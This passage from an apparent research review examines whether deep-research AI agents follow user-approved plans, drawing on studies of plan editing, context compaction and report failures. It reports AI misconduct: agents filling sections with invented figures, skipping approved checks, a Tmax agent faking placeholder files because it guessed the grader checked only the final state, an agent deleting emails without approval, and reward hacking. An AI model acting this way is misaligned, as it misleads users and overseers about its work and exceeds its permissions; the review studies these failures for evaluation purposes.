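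Such a comparison would need to check more than whether a fact appears somewhere in the run. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes numbers that an agent never produced from numbers that it did produce but assigned to the wrong experiment, and notes that earlier studies of unreliable reports did not separate the two. Grant rules could be misassigned in the same way. If the bakery's system finds that a national scheme has a limit of ten staff, and the report gives that limit for a regional scheme, a search of the log for "ten staff" will find a match and miss the error.

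## Does changing the plan change the report?

Editing the plan can change what an agent delivers, but no published study appears to have tested this with the plan that a commercial deep-research product displays. The most direct evidence comes from coding. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) traced 51 changes that software developers had requested in agents' plans and found that the agents carried out 42. Studies of deep research have instead varied the planning style, a fact about the user, or the guidance the system gets while it works. The reports usually changed, but it is often unclear how much the underlying research changed.

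### Why a matching report proves little

The bakery's question mentions Lyon, a staff of fewer than ten, electric ovens and 2027. A planner given this question will probably produce steps on size limits and deadlines, and a writer given only the question will probably cover the same topics. The plan and the report could match in every section even if the software discarded the plan as soon as the user approved it. The coding experiments in *From Plan to Action* showed that an agent may go through most of the usual steps with no plan in its prompt.

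A match between the plan and the report is more informative when the plan contains something that does not follow from the question. If the baker adds the step "Find out whether suppliers take old gas ovens in part exchange", and the report covers part exchange, the plan is a likely explanation. But some reports might cover the topic anyway, so testing this requires running the system repeatedly with and without the extra step and comparing how often the topic appears.

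### The missing experiment

A proper test would keep the question fixed, change one step of the plan at a time, and run each version repeatedly. For the bakery, there could be three edited versions to compare with the original:

- **Addition:** add the step on part exchange.
- **Deletion:** remove step E, on the 2027 deadlines.
- **Replacement:** replace step B, on regional grants, with a step on low-interest loans.

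The addition is the clearest test. The deletion is harder to interpret because the question still asks about 2027, so a system that keeps checking deadlines is serving the user well. A version that rewords a step without changing its meaning would also help, in case editing itself has an effect.

The researcher would then check the searches and the report separately. If the system searches for part exchange and reports what it found, the edit has changed both the searches and the report. If it searches but leaves the topic out of the report, the edit has changed only the searches. The system might also cover part exchange in the report without searching for it, and a user would probably think the edit had worked.

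A researcher could run a version of this test on Google's agent for programmers with plan review turned on. The agent might write a different plan each time, so the researcher would need to start every run from the same plan, perhaps by sending back that plan's full text as the requested change. Ten runs each of the original and the three edited versions would take about 13 hours at 20 minutes a run.

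Open-source systems would give researchers more control. *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) describes a system in which users can pause a run, edit the plan and resume. However, the benchmark results it highlights come from the system's fully autonomous mode, so they do not show what effect edits have. *InterDeepResearch* (2026) similarly aims to let users add requirements and redirect the research without starting again.

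### How much runs differ without an edit

Repeated runs are necessary because a deep-research system can give very different reports on the same question. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent Google's agent one question about cybersecurity ten times on the same day. They measured overlap as the number of items two reports share, divided by the number that appear in either. The median overlap was 0.12 for named things, such as organizations and products, and just over 0.01 for cited web addresses. A typical report had 162 names and 79 citations, so two such reports would share about 35 names and one or two citations.

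With this much variation, comparing whole reports would reveal little about an edit. Let $A$ be the runs with the original plan, $B$ the runs with the edited plan, and $\bar d$ the average distance between two runs, which is one minus their overlap. The effect of the edit is then the extra distance between versions:

$$\Delta = \bar d(A,B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\bar d(A,A) + \bar d(B,B)\right].$$

No distance can be greater than 1, so if two runs of the same version already differ by 0.88 in the names they mention, $\Delta$ cannot exceed 0.12. For citations, the limit is about 0.01, so even a complete change of subject would barely raise $\Delta$.

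A better measure is something specific to the edit, such as whether a run includes any search about part exchange. If two of ten runs with the original plan and eight of ten with the edited plan included such a search, a difference at least that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Ten runs per version could therefore be enough to detect a large effect.

Small effects on overall quality take far more runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of coding agents by Bjarnason and colleagues, in which detecting a 2-point difference in success rate took about 9 runs of a 500-task benchmark, and a 1-point difference took about 36.

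Some of the variation comes from the search engine. Shao, Asai and colleagues, in *DR Tulu* (2025), sent 100 queries to Google's search engine twice and got noticeably different results even when the two requests were almost simultaneous, and the results differed more after a week. *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests how well models find and organize research papers, also found more variation when models retrieved the material themselves than when they all received the same input. A plan-editing experiment should therefore alternate between the original and edited plans on the same day, because running all the edited plans a week later would confuse the effect of the edit with changes in the search results.

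Pykälä and Kaski supplied only the question, so each run could make a new plan, and their figures may overstate the variation under a fixed plan. They also tested only one question. The overlap between runs depended on the kind of name, with countries and hacking groups recurring fairly often but security products rarely.

### Simple and detailed planning

*DRBench* (Abaskohi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of planning, a cruder change than editing a single step. It contains 100 business research tasks built around invented companies. An agent has to search company files, emails and chats as well as the web. Its report should include particular facts, of which there are 1,093 across all the tasks, and leave out irrelevant ones planted as distractors.

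The team's agent can plan in three ways. Simple planning splits the question into a few sub-questions. Complex planning lists areas to investigate, expected sources and criteria for success. Adaptive planning adds new actions after each round of research to fill the gaps. These are the scores with GPT-4o, where a higher score is better:

| Planning | Expected facts found | Factuality | Distractors avoided | Report quality |
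|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 13.18 | 58.04 | 95.76 | 88.23 |
| Simple | 13.42 | 62.11 | 96.62 | 89.74 |
| Complex | 13.31 | 59.53 | 97.14 | 87.92 |
| Adaptive | 15.97 | 60.37 | 96.48 | 90.08 |
| Simple and adaptive | 14.83 | 55.29 | 96.55 | 88.96 |
| Complex and adaptive | 14.19 | 52.08 | 96.47 | 87.54 |

A plan written at the start made almost no difference to how many facts this agent found. The gains of 0.24 and 0.13 points are roughly one to three more facts out of 1,093, while adaptive planning added about 30. Adding an initial plan to adaptive planning made the results worse. The team suggests that the strategies overlapped, which made the planning redundant or unstable.

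The detail of the plan mattered more with other models. In this table, each cell gives the score for expected facts found, followed by factuality:

| Model | No research plan | Simple plan | Complex plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5 / 72.1 | 35.4 / 69.4 | 37.5 / 62.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.6 / 68.4 | 23.1 / 69.2 | 28.2 / 67.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 16.1 / 69.3 | 15.7 / 70.4 | 18.3 / 65.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.8 / 63.2 | 20.9 / 61.1 | 24.4 / 55.7 |

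With a complex plan, all four models found the most facts but had their lowest factuality scores. This drop may depend on the setting, because complex planning slightly improved both scores when the team gave GPT-5 the files directly.

The plan therefore probably affects this agent's report, at least when the plan is detailed. But the comparison does not show whether the agent followed any particular step, and a system that plans in more detail may also differ in other ways. The team estimated the error between repeated runs on only 15 of the tasks, so the smallest differences could be noise. Because no agent found the required facts on the open web, the results mainly concern searches of company files.

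### Changing one fact about the user

A report can also change a great deal when the searches appear to change only a little. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave agents pairs of requests that differed in one fact about the user. In one pair, both users wanted a two-week backpacking trip in Southeast Asia and had the same budget and interests, but one was male and the other female.

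In their method, called DRaligned, a judge model reads each search request and each report without knowing which user it was for. An output scores 1 if it fits only the first user, −1 if it fits only the second, and 0 if it fits both or neither. For a pair of runs, the separation is

$$d = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{2},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of the first and second user's runs. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 1 means that each user got an output specific to them. For searches, $s$ is the average over all the requests in a run.

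Across 24 tasks and five model families, the average separation was 0.15 for searches and 0.83 for reports. In 28 pairs where the judge could read both reports, the searches showed no difference between the users, but the reports differed in the expected direction in 27 of them. In an earlier study with one model, both users' runs visited the same broad sub-problem in 363 of 390 comparisons.

This suggests that much of the tailoring happens when the system writes its recommendations. However, the gap between 0.15 and 0.83 exaggerates this because the two scores measure different things, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If 3 of every 20 searches were specific to the user and the other 17 were neutral, the separation for searches would be 0.15. Three well-chosen searches might be all that the research needed, whereas a report can score 1 based on a single main recommendation.

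The earlier study also found signs that the research itself changed. In 41 of 57 sub-problems, the way agents divided up their searches differed more between the two users than between repeated runs for the same user. If the fact about the user made no difference, this should happen in roughly half the cases. A plan-editing experiment would need the same comparison with ordinary variation.

Similarly, if the baker adds the staff limit to the plan, the system might search for grants in general and apply the limit only when it writes the report. That would work only if the pages it had read stated the grants' staff limits.

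The study changed user information rather than a plan, and its evidence has other weaknesses. The judge could read both the searches and the reports for only 55 of the 110 pairs. The main runs used the models' lowest reasoning settings, and many were short. The paper also lists human judgments for 312 items, but those totals were scaled up from the proportions in a 13-item audit, in which the two main reviewers agreed on only eight items.

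### Guidance before, during and after the research

*IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a change of plan, because its agents can ask the user questions while planning. The researchers took 100 detailed research requests, each with an existing report, and shortened them to leave out some of what the user wanted. The agents could also ask for the missing information during the research and before writing. GPT-5.1 played the user and answered from the existing report, under instructions to give only high-level guidance.

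The score measures how closely the new report resembles the existing one. Across seven models, the questions and answers raised it by an average of 6.39 points on a 100-point scale. The score rose in 74.4% of the 700 cases and fell in 19.9%. The main test did not repeat runs of the same task, so ordinary variation between runs probably accounts for some of the increases and decreases.

The team also allowed questions at only one stage at a time, for two models on 30 tasks:

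| When the agent could ask | Maximum rounds of questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 73.71 | 53.49 |
| While planning | 1 | 75.78 | 62.31 |
| During the research | 3 | 75.27 | 57.69 |
| Before writing | 1 | 74.26 | 55.18 |
| At all three stages | 5 | 78.39 | 63.23 |

One round of questions during planning helped more than up to three rounds during the research, and much more than one round just before writing. If the answers had affected only the writing, late answers should have helped about as much as early ones. Early guidance therefore probably changed the research, although the agents may also have asked more useful questions at the start.

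However, a user's answer adds information about what the user wants, whereas an edit to a plan may only change how the system looks for it. The simulated user also knew the report used as the standard, so its answers could be expected to raise the score. When two people answered Gemini's questions instead on ten tasks, the average score rose from 71.25 to 76.76, compared with 78.42 for the simulated user, so the benefit does not depend entirely on the simulation.

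Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, gave guidance after a report was finished. The feedback described weaknesses in the research, such as reliance on summaries when official documents were available, and the agent then planned, searched and wrote again. For comparison, they also asked each agent to improve its report with no outside feedback. The table shows average scores out of 100 on 50 tasks:

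| Model | First report | After self-review | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

Agents also did more research after self-review, but their scores hardly changed. The improvement therefore came from the guidance, not just from another attempt or more searching. This is encouraging for plan editing, because users could provide similar guidance before the first report. But the feedback came from a model that had seen which scoring criteria the report failed, and few users could give such targeted advice.

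Guidance can also fail when the system cannot find the requested information. On a task about the finances of the exchange operator CME Group, GPT-4.1 received feedback to use quarterly filings instead of annual totals. The agent found some of the figures but declared one essential figure unavailable, so several calculations failed. It also replaced a correct income figure with a wrong one, and the score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

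Losses of this kind were common, but the feedback may not have caused them. After feedback, the revised reports no longer met 13% to 17% of the criteria that the first reports had met, and the share was similar after self-review (13% to 16%). Much of the loss probably came from rewriting the whole report. GPT-4.1 kept only 27% of its citations between the second and third versions. So if an unrelated section gets worse after someone edits a plan, the edit may not be the cause.

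### What happens when people edit plans

In the study by Felder and colleagues, 16 developers each reviewed plans for two new features in a bookmark manager. They used the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for one feature. For the other, they used Waypoint, a tool that lets users comment on individual parts of the plan. After the developers approved the plans, the agents carried them out alone.

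The agents followed 31 of the 33 requested changes in the Waypoint plans but only 11 of the 18 in the ordinary plans. Waypoint's instructions require the agent to test each item and record the evidence, which may explain much of the difference. Of the seven changes missed in the ordinary plans, six concerned planned tests, a final check or delivering the work in stages. One developer asked the agent to compare the finished work with every requirement. The approved plan included this comparison, but the agent finished without doing it. Three of the bakery's five steps are also checks, so a similar weakness in a deep-research system would matter a great deal.

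Tests of the finished software did not reveal these omissions. All 32 implementations passed every test of the required features, and so did 16 that agents wrote without a plan. Only tracing each change showed which ones were in the code. Even this does not prove that the edits caused the results, because the agents might have made some of the changes without being asked.

Editing a plan has more effect when the software ties each step to an action. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a simulated assistant that turned each main step into exactly one action. One task was to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, but the plan put both transactions in a single step. The assistant never completed the task when people could not edit the plan, but it succeeded 10% to 13% of the time when they could, because some of them fixed the step.

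Overall, however, editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, from 3.8 out of 5 to between 3.6 and 3.7. People improved the currency plan but damaged plans that had started out perfect. On the three tasks with flawed plans, only 3% to 27% of people judged correctly whether to trust the plan, depending on the task and what they could edit. Most trusted the flawed plans. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its mistakes are out of date, but people may still have difficulty noticing mistakes in plans.

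Professional developers do not always read plans carefully either. In interviews before the Waypoint study, six of ten developers described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing them through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. The tool made developers more willing to let the agent proceed but did not significantly improve their scores on a short comprehension quiz. Similarly, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

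A more promising approach is to make people question the plan before they accept the result. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Participants thought questions about what would happen if a step changed were more helpful, but these reduced overreliance less. A deep-research product could, for example, prompt the baker to check whether the plan assumes that every grant is open to firms of any size.

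Reviewing the plan carefully does not establish that the system followed it. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) often treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of its work and checked the plan instead of the code to save effort. In the Waypoint study, checking only the plans would have missed all nine requested changes that the approved plans included but the agents did not carry out.

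## Why do plan, searches and report come apart?

The best-tested cause is that instructions get lost during long runs. When software frees up space by summarising what a model has read, the summary often leaves out part of what the user asked for. The evidence for most of the other causes comes from examining finished runs, which can show that something went wrong but usually not why.

| Cause | Evidence so far |
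|---|---|
| The system plans before it knows what sources exist | Observed in failure analyses, with some indirect support from experiments |
| The plan loses influence as the context fills or the software summarises it | Shown by experiment for other instructions, but not for displayed plans |
| Findings disappear when one agent hands over to another | Observed, but not separated from other causes |
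| The system cannot reach a planned source and fills the section anyway | Observed in individual runs |
| The writer adds general or invented material where evidence is thin | Observed often, but the reason is only proposed |
| Training and grading reward a polished report | Proposed for deep research, with experiments on related systems |

Misleading web pages can also turn the research towards a false conclusion, as Zhu, Li and colleagues found in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026).

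### Planning before the sources are known

A plan written before the first search is partly a guess about what the system will find. Step E of the bakery's plan, on deadlines for 2027, depends on the funders having already published them. If they haven't, the system can revise the plan, report the gap, or write the section anyway.

Some systems write the section anyway. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) examined about 1,000 reports and sorted their failures into a taxonomy called DEFT. Five language models first labelled the failures. The team merged these labels into 51 concepts, then worked with human experts over three rounds to merge the concepts into 14 types in three groups.

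| Group | Share of failures | Most common type in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 38.8% | Invented content (19.0%) |
| Retrieval | 33.1% | Too little outside information (16.3%) |
| Reasoning | 28.1% | Shallow analysis (11.1%) |

These are shares of all the failures, not of the reports. To check the labels, three experts independently coded a sample of runs in each round and then discussed their disagreements. At the end, the team compared the labels of four experts with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two agents that had played no part in building the taxonomy. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

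$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The averages were 0.82 and 0.85 for the two agents, which is good. However, the published values are for the three broad groups, so it is unclear how reliably the coders could recognise a single type.

One of the 14 failure types is rigid planning, in which an agent keeps to its plan even when its results show that the plan should change. It accounts for 5.6% of the failures. In the documented case, a user asked Perplexity's system to review twenty years of research on corrosion inhibitors for carbon steel, using statistics from publication databases. The system planned 13 sub-goals and 11 chapters. When it could not get into the databases, it kept the outline and filled each section with material it had generated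 itself, so comparing the report with the plan would have shown nothing missing.

The 5.6% figure probably understates the problem, because coders could also record the result of a rigid plan as invented content. However, the coders had to infer the cause from the run, and the OPPO team says only that the failure "may" come from a habit of filling in templates. DRBench offers some indirect experimental support, since its agent found more of the expected facts when it could add steps after each round of research. An early plan does no harm if the system revises it and tells the user.

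### Losing the plan during the run

A plan may lose influence even before the software removes any of it. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on managing long contexts, cites tests in which models became between 13.9% and 85% less accurate as their inputs grew, even though the inputs still contained all the relevant information. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that many agents drifted from their goals under pressure from their context, although most of the models did extremely well on single-turn tests.

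Agents do not often follow one irrelevant result after another. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to diagnose complete runs on four sets of search tasks, each with about 100 questions. For each of two models, GPT-5 found long detours through irrelevant pages in at most 9 runs per set. This fits the low deviation rates that Zhan and colleagues reported and their evidence that agents settle on early findings.

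Drift within the topic was much more common in one of the two deep-research systems that Yu and colleagues examined. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 in which the judge found each problem, and a run could have more than one.

| Finding | Open Deep Research with GPT-5 | Step Deep Research with Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 44 | 13 |
| Goal drift | 51 | 7 |
| Claims without support in the evidence | 25 | 80 |
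| Ignored contradictions or relied too much on one source | 10 | 23 |

Yu and colleagues attribute goal drift to a growing context that dilutes the user's request. But they wrote this explanation into their definition of the error and did not test it by varying context length. The judge could observe only that a report strayed from the user's constraints or format. The two systems also run on different models, so the gap between 51 and 7 could come from the model, the software or both.

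The evidence about summaries is much better. When the context window is nearly full, many agents use compaction, in which a model summarises the run so far and continues from the summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took long records of chats, tool use and deep research, and added an instruction about how to work. They then compacted the records, mostly at about 100,000 tokens, and checked whether the instruction was still there.

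On average, 17% of the instructions survived compaction, but only 5.4% did in the deep-research records. The second figure may understate what typical software keeps, because two of the methods wrote no summary and kept almost nothing. When the same model produced both the research and the summary, 8.4% survived. The best compactor, GPT-5.4-mini, kept 98% of the instructions in one setting and 6.7% in another.

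Two further results make it fairly clear that compacting long contexts causes the loss. In the tool-use records, about 90% of the instructions survived when the context was 10,000 tokens, and the share fell as the context grew. The loss was also easy to repair. A small model copied the user's constraints into a separate list, which the software added to each summary. For deep research, the list held 95.1% of the instructions. In a test with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the instruction rose from 53.7% to 96.3%.

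The loss can change what an agent does. In another of the team's experiments, an agent was told to suggest emails to delete but to wait for the user's approval before acting. It deleted none in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted some without approval in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the instruction to wait was missing from the summary.

A research plan describes the task itself, which summaries keep better than these instructions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that in real sessions between programmers and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. In the bakery's case, "Find regional grant schemes" would therefore probably survive more often than "Open each scheme's official page before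 listing it". *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, offers the plausible explanation that summarisers are designed to keep information useful for the task, and a constraint doesn't appear useful if it never comes up again until the agent violates it.

A summary can also replace the plan with a new one. The compaction prompt in *RECAP* (2026) calls for a summary of the progress so far and "clear next steps". The software then keeps the original request, the summary and the latest action, and removes the rest. The user's question is kept word for word, but a plan that the model wrote afterwards is kept only as the summary restates it. If the summary in the bakery example ended with "finish the regional schemes, then write the report", the working plan would no longer include step E, though the user's screen would still show it.

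Compaction, in which the software summarizes the context to save space, need not ruin the result. For two models with windows of 1 million tokens, Salle and colleagues found that task scores barely changed whether the software compacted at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. The agents could reread their own files and recover most of what the summaries left out, which is a good reason to store a research plan in a file. Rules that existed only in the context could not be recovered this way. On one benchmark with three rules against cheating, about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the coding agent Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make it less accurate.

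The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. In one run, it planned to test a method with several settings, but after later changes its code effectively tested only one. The paper it wrote still described the broader test. *From Fluent to Verifiable*, which describes this run, attributes the mismatch to lost context. That is a reasonable explanation, but nobody reran the experiment with the plan restored to see whether the fault disappeared.

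### Losing findings between agents

When subagents do the searching, the agent that writes the report may see only their notes. Suppose one of the bakery's subagents reads that a scheme is for firms with fewer than ten employees, including apprentices, and records this as "open to small firms". The search followed the plan, and the writer may report the notes accurately, but it cannot apply the user's limit because the page was never in its context window.

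The compaction experiments suggest that this kind of loss is likely. The prompt in *RECAP* describes the summary as a handover to another agent, although the same model usually continues the work. But Salle and colleagues left subagents for future research, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested instructions rather than findings. Neither study measured what a subagent's notes leave out.

Failure analyses do not isolate the effect of handovers either. *From Fluent to Verifiable* cites a study of about 1,642 runs of multi-agent systems, in which lost context and poor coordination were among the causes of failure. Errors in specifying or dividing the task made up 44.2% of the failures. Handovers can therefore account for at most the other 55.8%, which also includes failures caused by weak checking.

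In one DEFT case, a relevant finding went unused, though not necessarily because of a handover. Google's system had to estimate the market for carbon contact strips, the parts through which metro trains draw current. It cited a 2023 paper about unusual wear on the Guangzhou metro in its report, but based its calculation on a replacement rate from a 2017 report on high-speed trains. The two DEFT types for failing to use or combine information make up only 5.2% of the failures. That share may be too low, since a coder would have trouble noticing a finding that was missing from the report entirely.

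Passing all the evidence to the writer may not solve the problem, since WebWeaver's writer did worse with all of it in context than when it retrieved only the evidence cited for each section. A better test of handovers would use the same pages and writer, and vary only whether the notes had to include the exact text about each of the user's conditions.

### When a planned source is out of reach

Blocked web pages can stop a system from following its plan. Yu and colleagues found that websites blocked an agent running MiroThinker-30B in 1,127 of 19,574 steps, or 5.8%. The rate ranged from 0.7% to 8.4% across sets of questions. At the overall rate, an 80-step run would be blocked four or five times.

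A block does little harm if the system finds another source or tells the user about the gap. In one of Yu and colleagues' cases, the system apparently did neither. The task was to find evidence on whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year has a measurable effect on its region. The system failed to open many of the sources it cited, but its report attributed precise figures to them, including 5,512 direct jobs and $425.3 million in wages for one airport. Some of these figures may have come from extracts in search results rather than being invented. The judge found no goal drift because the report stayed on the question.

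The corrosion report had the same problem on a larger scale, because the system could not reach the databases its whole plan depended on. An even clearer example comes from a different kind of agent, a small model that *Tmax* (2026) trained to carry out tasks in a computer's command line. While processing a set of invoices, the model accidentally deleted the original documents. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. Its reasoning included the guess that the evaluation would probably check only the final state. The run scored 0, but plausible invented figures in a research report would be harder to catch.

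These cases show that agents sometimes fill a gap they could have reported, but not how often an unreachable source leads to this, because none of the studies compared matching runs with and without access to a source. A fairly simple experiment would be to block one page that a plan depends on and check whether the report says the page was unavailable.

### Filling thin sections with general material

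Even when every page opens normally, a section can also lack evidence because the searches found little or the system stopped too soon. The writer may then fill the section with general advice, such as applying early because funds can run out. This advice would probably pass a fact check, but it does not answer the bakery's question.

DEFT describes a closely similar case, in which the agent WebThinker had to build and test a model of financial risk from ten years of data. The agent reported finding that lending networks between banks have "small-world properties", meaning roughly that a few links connect any two banks. Researchers in the field already knew this, and the agent had not derived it from the data.

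Invented content is easier to recognise as a fault, and it was the most common of DEFT's 14 types of fault. In a report on three well-known investors, Kimi K2 wrote that one of them had earned an audited return of 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023. His results are generally not public, so the OPPO team concluded that the model had probably made up the number.

The OPPO team also found that too little searching and invented content tended to occur together, and takes this as confirmation that one leads to the other. That seems plausible, but a difficult task could cause both. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that systems differ greatly in how often they make unsupported claims. Step Deep Research did so in 80 of 100 runs, and in 60 of those the judge found no other type of error. For Open Deep Research, the corresponding figures were 25 and 5.

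The rates in DEFT may be higher than in ordinary use because some of its tasks required more than web research can provide. One called for interviews with five to eight industry experts, and another for a paper of at least 10,000 words. A system that cannot interview anyone has to admit this, leave the section out or fill it with something else. Users who ask for a shorter report and accept "not found" as an answer might see less filler, though the OPPO team did not test this.

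### Rewarding the report and not the process

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the score depends only on the report, a search for the bakery's 2027 deadlines may not raise the score. The search might add one line to the report, and a judge who does not know the correct dates may give the same score without that line.

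*OpenReward* (2025) found experimental evidence for this effect in a related task, training a model to judge long answers with the help of tools. When the reward depended only on the final judgement, the model searched too little. When it was also rewarded for using tools, whether or not its judgement was right, it searched too much. Rewarding tool use only when the judgement was correct worked best. Developers of deep-research systems face much the same choice about how to reward tool use.

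Rewards for the process can go wrong too. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) uses the term "tool-call hacking" for when deep-research agents exploit the reward through how they call tools. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a reward based on an inaccurate log can give credit for steps that never happened. It adds that developers who release a research agent usually do not release an exact, rerunnable version of the reward. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether training taught a particular product to neglect its plan.

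Differences between models suggest that training matters. Yu and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and MiroThinker-30B in the same software with the same two tools. On one set of 100 questions, GPT-5-mini stopped searching too early in 75 runs and MiroThinker-30B in 1. The shared software cannot explain that difference, but many aspects of how the companies built the models could, and the comparison does not show which reward was responsible.

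Grading can favour polish even where it plays no part in training. RACE, the report score from DeepResearch Bench, is an example. The OPPO team published RACE scores alongside a separate score for failures in generation, such as invention, repetition and the wrong format. It calculated the second score as

$$S = 100 \cos\left(\frac{E}{100} \cdot \frac{\pi}{2}\right),$$

where $E$ is the number of errors in 100 tasks. Solving for $E$ gives the last column of this table:

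| System | RACE score | Generation errors in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 50.95 | 29 |
| Kimi K2 | 48.28 | 87 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 46.25 | 71 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 41.62 | 80 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 30.06 | 69 |

Kimi K2 had three times as many errors as Gemini but scored less than 3 points lower on RACE. Tongyi-DeepResearch had fewer errors than Kimi K2 but scored far lower. Gemini may also have an advantage because RACE's reference reports came from an earlier run of the same product. A developer who used RACE to choose between versions of a system would learn little about how much each version invents.

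*From Fluent to Verifiable* uses the term "objective drift" for a related failure, in which a system ends up claiming success on a goal that its measurements did not test. In its main example, the AI Scientist had to reduce the computation needed to train a model while maintaining accuracy. Accuracy went up, but the new method used 23% more computing operations and took 18% longer. The AI Scientist's paper still presented the result as improved training efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence.

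The case comes from an evaluation by Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, which also reports that the experiment used more resources, contrary to its goal. *From Fluent to Verifiable* explains that the plan simplified the goal, the experiment measured the simplified version, and the reviewing model checked whether the manuscript was internally consistent. None of these steps compared the measurement with the original goal. The paper attributes this to systems that reward a coherent manuscript, but this explanation is only a proposal. Beel and colleagues ran the AI Scientist on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, so the case is better evidence of what the software accepted than of what training rewarded.

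Something similar could happen to the bakery without any invented facts. The system might treat "find grants that will be open in 2027" as "find as many grants as possible", collect twelve schemes, and call them a comprehensive list of the bakery's options. A reviewing model that checked the twelve descriptions against their sources would find them accurate, even if all twelve schemes closed in 2026.

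## How can one check that a report answers the question asked and not a more general one?

The most dependable check is to list the conditions in the question and find the sentence in the report that settles each one. It needs no special software, and judge models' verdicts seem to match people's more closely on narrow yes-or-no questions than on overall ratings. Researchers have also tested rubrics that experts write for a single task. Three other checks, which use a second question for comparison, are plausible, but nobody appears to have validated them on deep-research reports.

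A report can be accurate and on topic but still answer a more general question than the one asked. One can check by changing the question's conditions and asking whether the report would change much. If the bakery in Lyon had sixty staff instead of fewer than ten, or wanted a grant that is open in 2026 instead of 2027, some schemes would become available and others would drop out. A report that would still recommend the same schemes with the same advice answers a general question about grants for French bakeries. This check requires knowing the schemes' rules, because if every scheme accepted firms of any size, a different staff number should not change the recommendations.

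Checking facts and citations won't reveal the fault, and neither will a low neglect rate, which concerns the research and not the report.

| Check | Extra cost | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Find the sentence that settles each condition | Minutes by hand, or a model call | Several benchmarks, with tests against human judgment |
| Score the report against a rubric for the task | Often hours of expert work per question | Several benchmarks, with tests against human judgment |
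| Change one condition and run the system again | Several more runs | Proposal, with related studies |
| Infer the question from the report | A model call | Proposal for long reports, adapted from a method for short answers |
| Compare with a report on the general question | At least one more run | Proposal |

### Finding the sentence that settles each condition

Suppose the bakery receives this short report, in which the schemes are invented:

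> French food businesses can get help paying to replace gas equipment. The national Clean Kitchens Fund pays firms with fewer than 50 employees up to 40% of the price of efficient electric equipment, including bakery ovens. In the Lyon area, the Craft Transition Grant supports small firms that cut their use of fossil fuels. Both schemes have opened every year recently, but funds can run out, so it is best to apply early. The bakery therefore has a good chance of getting support for its new ovens.

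Every sentence in the report except the last is true and has a good citation. To audit the report, the baker makes a table. For each scheme and condition, the baker copies out the sentence that would let a reader decide whether the scheme meets the condition, then lists the plan step that should have dealt with the condition and the matching search in the log.

| Condition and scheme | Plan step | Search | Words in the report | Verdict |
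|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon, national fund | A | "national grants electric equipment" | "national Clean Kitchens Fund" | Met |
| Lyon, regional grant | B | "Lyon grants craft business energy" | "In the Lyon area" | Met |
| Under ten staff, national fund | C | "Clean Kitchens Fund company size" | "fewer than 50 employees" | Met |
| Under ten staff, regional grant | C | None | "small firms" | Not settled |
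| Electric ovens, national fund | D | "Clean Kitchens Fund eligible equipment" | "including bakery ovens" | Met |
| Electric ovens, regional grant | D | None | "cut their use of fossil fuels" | Not settled |
| Open in 2027, national fund | E | None | "opened every year recently" | Not settled |
| Open in 2027, regional grant | E | None | "opened every year recently" | Not settled |

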